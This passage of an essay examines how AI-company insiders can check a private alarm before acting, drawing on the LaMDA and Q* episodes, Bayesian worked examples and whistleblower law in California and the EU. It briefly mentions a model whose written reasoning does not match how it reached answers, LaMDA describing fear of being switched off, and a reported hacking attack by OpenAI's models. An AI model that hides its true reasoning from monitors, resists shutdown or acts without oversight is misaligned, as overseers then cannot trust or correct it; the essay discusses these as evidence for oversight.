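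METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. METR had tested the model since its release, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

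The staff's impressions therefore supported a conclusion that was probably right, but they weren't good enough evidence for it. METR recommended that Anthropic survey a larger sample of staff, with more detailed answer options and different framing, and also use other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

### Two public alarms

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing the company's chatbot LaMDA in 2021 to see whether it produced hateful language. In long conversations about religion, rights and fear, LaMDA's replies described it as a person who was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine concluded that it was sentient. After Google's executives rejected his case, he took it to *The Washington Post* in June 2022 and published an edited transcript. Google dismissed him that July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

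Lemoine was right that LaMDA could hold a far more convincing conversation than most people then thought possible. The public didn't find out how convincing such systems were until OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. But a model trained on human writing would probably talk about fear whether or not it felt any, so the transcript had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question of sentience. Google said that hundreds of its staff had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached his conclusion. Hundreds of millions of people have since had similar conversations with chatbots. Philosophers still disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, and Lemoine's private evidence would not have settled the question.

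The other alarm is harder to judge because the public has never seen it. On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Some people at the company thought that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough towards AI that surpasses humans at most economically valuable work. Q* could only solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren, but its reliability made researchers optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one.

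Some of this held up. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that the project was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and in September the company released the reasoning model o1. Its training method drove much of the progress that followed, including the gold-medal result in mathematics, so anyone who saw a breakthrough in those early results was right. But OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk under its own safety rules, and its release did no known catastrophic harm. An outside law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Without the letter, outsiders can't tell whether its writers were warning about this model or about what might come years later, so they can't judge whether the warning was wrong.

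In both cases the insiders seem to have been more reliable about what a system could do than about what its abilities meant. This is weak evidence, because famous cases aren't a fair sample. Lemoine became famous partly because his claim was so strange, and other whistleblowers did because events proved them right. Suppose insiders raise 1,000 alarms and 400 of them are right. If journalists cover 5% of the correct alarms and 1% of the mistaken ones, 77% of the famous alarms will be right. If journalists prefer strange stories and cover 1% of the correct alarms and 5% of the mistaken ones, only 12% will be.

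Ordinary workplace reports are a fairer sample. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of employers, found that the typical employer substantiated about 45% of the reports it investigated in 2023. The other 55% were not all false, since investigators may find too little evidence either way, and employers investigating themselves may prefer to find nothing. Most of these reports also concern past events, such as harassment or a false expenses claim. The figure may be a reasonable starting point for judging an employee's claim that someone switched off a safeguard, but it doesn't show how often employees are right about what a new technology will do.

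## Testing a private judgment before acting on it

Nobody has recorded how often AI company insiders are right when they want to take a drastic step, so an insider can't use an average to estimate how likely she is to be right. But she can test her judgment in five steps before acting on it. A board member, regulator or journalist who hears her claim can ask her about each step.

### Writing down the evidence

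The researcher should first write down her evidence separately from her conclusion. For example, her evidence might be that the written reasoning didn't match how the model reached its answer in 34 of 100 test runs (the numbers are invented). The conclusion that the company is misleading the public goes beyond that evidence.

An insider can note where each piece of evidence came from and how likely she would have been to see it if the company's statement were fair. For example, if a model fails a test a third of the time, but models that companies monitor successfully fail it just as often, the result hardly changes the odds that the statement is fair, however alarming it first looked.

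This step corrects the habit of treating a conclusion as an observation. It also helps people who hear the claim, because they can learn from the evidence and still reject the conclusion, as some analysts apparently did with the intelligence reports.

The step fails if she writes down only what alarmed her. She can partly correct for this by listing what she would expect to find if she were wrong and noting whether she has looked for it. She also has to keep her notes where the company's rules allow her to store confidential results.

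### Finding out who else has seen it

Next she should ask who else has the evidence, because she can claim to know more only than people who haven't seen it. If nobody else has seen it, she can learn nothing from other people's inaction, but nobody has checked her interpretation. If her whole team has seen it, their views matter a great deal.

An insider should ask her colleagues if she can, because their answers are much stronger evidence than their silence. If a colleague who is right 75% of the time says frankly that he is against the step, the odds that it is good fall by a factor of 3. If such colleagues would act on a favourable view only one time in ten, about twenty-one of them would have to stay silent to lower the odds as much.

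An insider should ask a colleague what he made of the results before telling him what she thinks, because a colleague who hears "I think this is terrifying, don't you?" may agree out of politeness or worry. Even if she asks first, a frightened colleague may give whatever answer feels safest.

### Predicting what others will do

The researcher's private information concerns the model, so she should separately list what other people would have to do for publication to help. Suppose it would help only if journalists reported the results accurately, a regulator took them up, the regulator had the power to act, and the company improved its monitoring instead of just restricting access to its tests. If she thinks each of these is 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is only 24%.

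She can learn almost nothing about the first three from her test results, but she may have an advantage on the last one. In the essay that put the value of inside information at two and a half months, Buck and Anders wrote that it would be useful to know how a company works internally and how trustworthy its people are, and that outsiders find this hard to assess. But knowing the company doesn't help much in predicting what the public will do, as ChatGPT's makers found.

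Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by listing more steps that it depends on, and publication might do good in some way she hasn't thought of. Doing nothing also depends on other people. If she expects management to fix the problem quietly, she should list the steps that would require and estimate the probability of each, too.

### Deciding in advance what would change her mind

People who already hold a view can usually explain away a result that goes against it. This is harder if they wrote down beforehand which results would count against the view. The researcher might commit in writing to dropping her claim if a second test, using a different method, finds mismatches in fewer than 5% of runs.

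She can also work out how much each result should change her confidence. Suppose the second test would find frequent mismatches 90% of the time if she is right and 30% of the time if she is wrong. Frequent mismatches would multiply her odds of being right by 3, and a reassuring result would divide them by 7. If she starts at even odds, she has a 60% chance of ending up at 75% and a 40% chance of ending up at 12.5%. The weighted average is still 50%, so she isn't testing her judgment if she expects to be more convinced whatever the test finds.

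This step fails if she sets a condition that nothing could meet, such as proof that the model is completely safe, or if the company never runs the second test. It also does little to test her predictions about governments and rivals, because most of the evidence would arrive only after she had acted.

### Asking someone with a different background

The last step is to get a judgment from someone who has the evidence but came to it by a different route. An informed outsider may correct a bias that the researcher shares with her colleagues, which more data can't do. METR's staff were in a position to do this when Anthropic let them examine its internal data. Inside the company, the nearest equivalent might be a long-serving security engineer who already has access to the results and has never worried much about AI.

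An insider who tests her judgment on an outsider should choose him before she knows his opinion. Suppose he agrees with her 80% of the time if she is right and 20% of the time if she is wrong, so that his agreement multiplies her odds of being right by 4. If she instead asks four such people, who judge independently, and counts only one who agrees, she will find at least one supporter 99.8% of the time when she is right and 59% of the time when she is wrong. Finding a supporter then multiplies her odds by only 1.7. This is the unilateralist's curse with advisers in place of people who can act, so anyone judging her claim should ask how many people she consulted and what the others said.

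An outsider can be biased too. He may depend on the company for future access, or belong to the same small community of AI safety researchers as the insider. The more common problem is that he hasn't seen the evidence, and the insider has no right to show it to him.

### Lawful routes to a second opinion in December 2026

The easiest people to ask are colleagues who are already allowed to see the evidence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to give certain staff a way to report a catastrophic danger anonymously. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses.

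An internal report can settle many factual questions, since someone may know of a later test or may already be fixing the problem. It is much less useful for deciding whether the company has misled the public, because the people answering may have written the public statement or may have to defend it. Reporting internally doesn't rule out going to an authority later. *Call on AI Companies* cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that three-quarters of the people who won its whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the matter at work.

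LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but that the section on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone who is sincere but has weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that section if the company identified and punished her.

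A lawyer can tell her which side of that line she is likely to be on. AIWI's *Contact Hub* directs worried staff to organisations that support whistleblowers, and these can bring in AIWI's experts for technical guidance. She may be able to speak more frankly with such an organisation than with most people, because legal privilege can cover confidential information she shares with it for advice. Legal advice can settle what she may say, to whom and with what protection, but not whether the model is dangerous or whether a lawful step is wise.

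For the technical question, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a free service called *Third Opinion*. Someone at a frontier AI company can use it to anonymously ask independent experts a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that would identify her or her employer. AIWI's staff help her reword the question, find suitable experts, and relay the answers and any follow-up. This can take several weeks, and AIWI doesn't promise to find an expert or that the expert will be right.

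AIWI illustrates the service with an imaginary employee, Tom, whose company doesn't publish its safety evaluations. He first wants to ask, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The staff help him ask instead what should determine whether a lab publishes them, and what other leading companies have done. He can then apply the answer to his own company without telling anyone about its practices.

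The researcher could ask in the same way how worrying it would be if a model's written reasoning often failed to match how it reached its answers, and what would make this more or less worrying. If three experts replied that it was common and manageable, she would have learned something important. But they would be judging her description, not the results, so they could not tell if the test was faulty or if she had left out something reassuring. *Third Opinion* checks her reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, and its experts are therefore not informed outsiders in the full sense. Its purpose is deliberately narrow. *Launching Third Opinion* describes the service as a way to find out whether a concern is well founded, and says that it does not support sharing confidential information with third parties.

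#### Reports to authorities in California

An authority can examine an insider's evidence directly. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has power over them or can deal with the problem. The provision doesn't mention journalists or the public. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

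Employees may report a danger that breaks no law only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court may have to decide. The law generally doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, even though companies often use contractors to test models. The danger must also fit the law's definition, which includes a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A huge cyberattack that a person directed would not qualify.

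The researcher may do better to report the developer's statement as misleading. SB 53 also prohibits the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe this rule was broken and reports it to the authorities. She would have to show reasonable cause to think the statement was misleading, but would not need to show that the model could kill fifty people. Her lawyer would have to judge whether "well understood" counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

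The authorities' power to act on a report is less clear. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, reported that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert, which should help it judge technical claims.

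Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, and says California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, according to METR (2026). From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits. The auditors will see inside the companies, but they will check whether a company followed its procedures, and a company could do that and still have a dangerous model.

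#### Reports to the European Union

The EU's AI Office has had a confidential reporting tool since November 2025, and it is open to more people than California's. Anyone who learned of a possible violation through work can use it, including contractors and suppliers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously and without proof, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office has committed to confirming receipt within seven days and normally to reporting back on its investigation within three months, or six at most, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025).

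On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On the same day, the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to protect people who report breaches of the Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Directive also allows disclosure to the press or the public in some cases, but member states have often made this a last resort, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

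An employee in California can use the EU tool, but EU law won't protect her from retaliation unless she has a contract under EU law. AIWI notes that she might qualify for SEC protection if her information showed that the company had materially misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure and a lawyer.

The AI Office is the closest on this list to an informed outsider with power. It can demand access to a model, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. It can decide whether a company has broken the Act, but it has no reason to judge whether the researcher would be right to publish. It may also be slow, because its evaluation unit had only 36 people days before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to examine every worrying test result in the industry.

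#### The federal bill

American employees still can't rely on a federal law written for them. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to a Senate committee when its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. LawAI explains that it would cover dangers that break no law, as well as security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or criminals steal a company's models or technical secrets. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of a vote and noted that the amendment would also protect contractors.

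The defence bill was unfinished in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared a version the full House had passed with one that had got only as far as a Senate committee. On 12 November senators were still arguing over other parts of the bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Until the whistleblower protections pass, a lawyer should treat them as a proposal. If they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their supporters will have to start again.

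### A worked case with invented figures

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen evidence that an important safeguard doesn't work. She is considering a drastic step, such as publicly calling on the government to halt the company's training. The figures that follow are invented.

Before seeing the evidence, she would have put the odds that such a step would do good at 0.25, or 1 to 4. She judges the evidence to be twelve times as likely if the step would do good as if it would do harm, which raises the odds to 3. To allow for overconfidence, she replaces the 12 with its square root, about 3.5, which lowers the odds to 0.87. Twenty colleagues have seen the same evidence and done nothing. Because they rarely act on anything, their inaction counts less against the step than it otherwise would, and she multiplies the odds by 0.35. Finally, an auditor who was given access by the company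 examines the evidence and agrees with her, so she multiplies the odds by 4.

| What she takes into account | Factor | Odds that the step would do good | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her view beforehand | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The evidence, corrected for overconfidence | 3.5 | 0.87 | 46% |
| Twenty silent colleagues | 0.35 | 0.30 | 23% |
| The auditor's agreement | 4 | 1.2 | 55% |

If a mistake would do three times as much harm as a success would do good, the step is worth taking only if the odds that it helps are above 3. At her corrected odds of 1.2, the step looks slightly more likely to help than to harm, but taking it would, on average, do net harm equal to about 0.8 of the good a success would do. Even at her uncorrected odds of 3, she would only have broken even.

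Taking the square root is exactly the right correction if her errors have twice the variance she thinks, assuming that errors follow a normal curve and the step is worth either +1 or −1. The factor of 4 is more doubtful. Multiplying it by 3.5 gives 14, which is more than the 12 she first claimed for the evidence. That could be right if the auditor knows something about how governments respond. If he has only read the same documents, his agreement should at most restore the original 12, which would make the final odds about 1.05.

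Some of these inputs matter much more than others. The next table varies two of them and holds the rest fixed. The rows vary how often a colleague who favoured the step would act on that view, assuming that each colleague judges independently and is right 75% of the time. The columns vary how much she discounts her own reading of the evidence.

| Chance that a colleague in favour would act | No discount (12) | Square root (3.5) | Cube root (2.3) |
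|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Removing the heaviest discount on her evidence multiplies the odds by about 5. Assuming that colleagues act 1% of the time instead of 25% multiplies them by about 16. The answer therefore depends more on her guess about why twenty people have done nothing than on her confidence in her own evidence, and she has probably thought least about that guess. If her colleagues would act a quarter of the time, the step fails even if she trusts her evidence completely.

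She can replace part of that guess by asking some of the twenty. If two of them told her frankly that they favoured the step, and had reached that view independently, the odds would be just above 3 even without the auditor. If the two had formed their view together, it should count as one opinion, and the odds would be about 1. If both were against the step, the odds would be below 0.04.

Now suppose she considers a protected report to an authority instead. Without any help from the auditor, she puts the odds that it would do good at 0.30, and she thinks a mistaken report would do only a fifth as much harm as a useful one would do good. The report is worth making at any odds above 0.2, so it passes. Odds of 0.30 are a probability of 23%, so the report would probably do no good, but she can accept that because the authority will check her claim before acting. She can also still decide later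 whether to call publicly for a halt, which she could not take back.

The margin is narrow. If a mistaken report did a third as much harm as a useful one does good, the odds would have to exceed 0.33 and the report would fail the test. The harm could be that large if hundreds of employees sent every concern with a 23% chance of being useful to an office with a few dozen staff, because the weak reports would delay the good ones. Her odds for the report also need a separate estimate. They are lower if the authority can't act unless a law has been broken. But her colleagues' inaction is weaker evidence against a report than against a public step, since some of them may have already reported without telling her.

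Her legal protection depends on whether she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports, not on the arithmetic or on whether reporting it will do any good.
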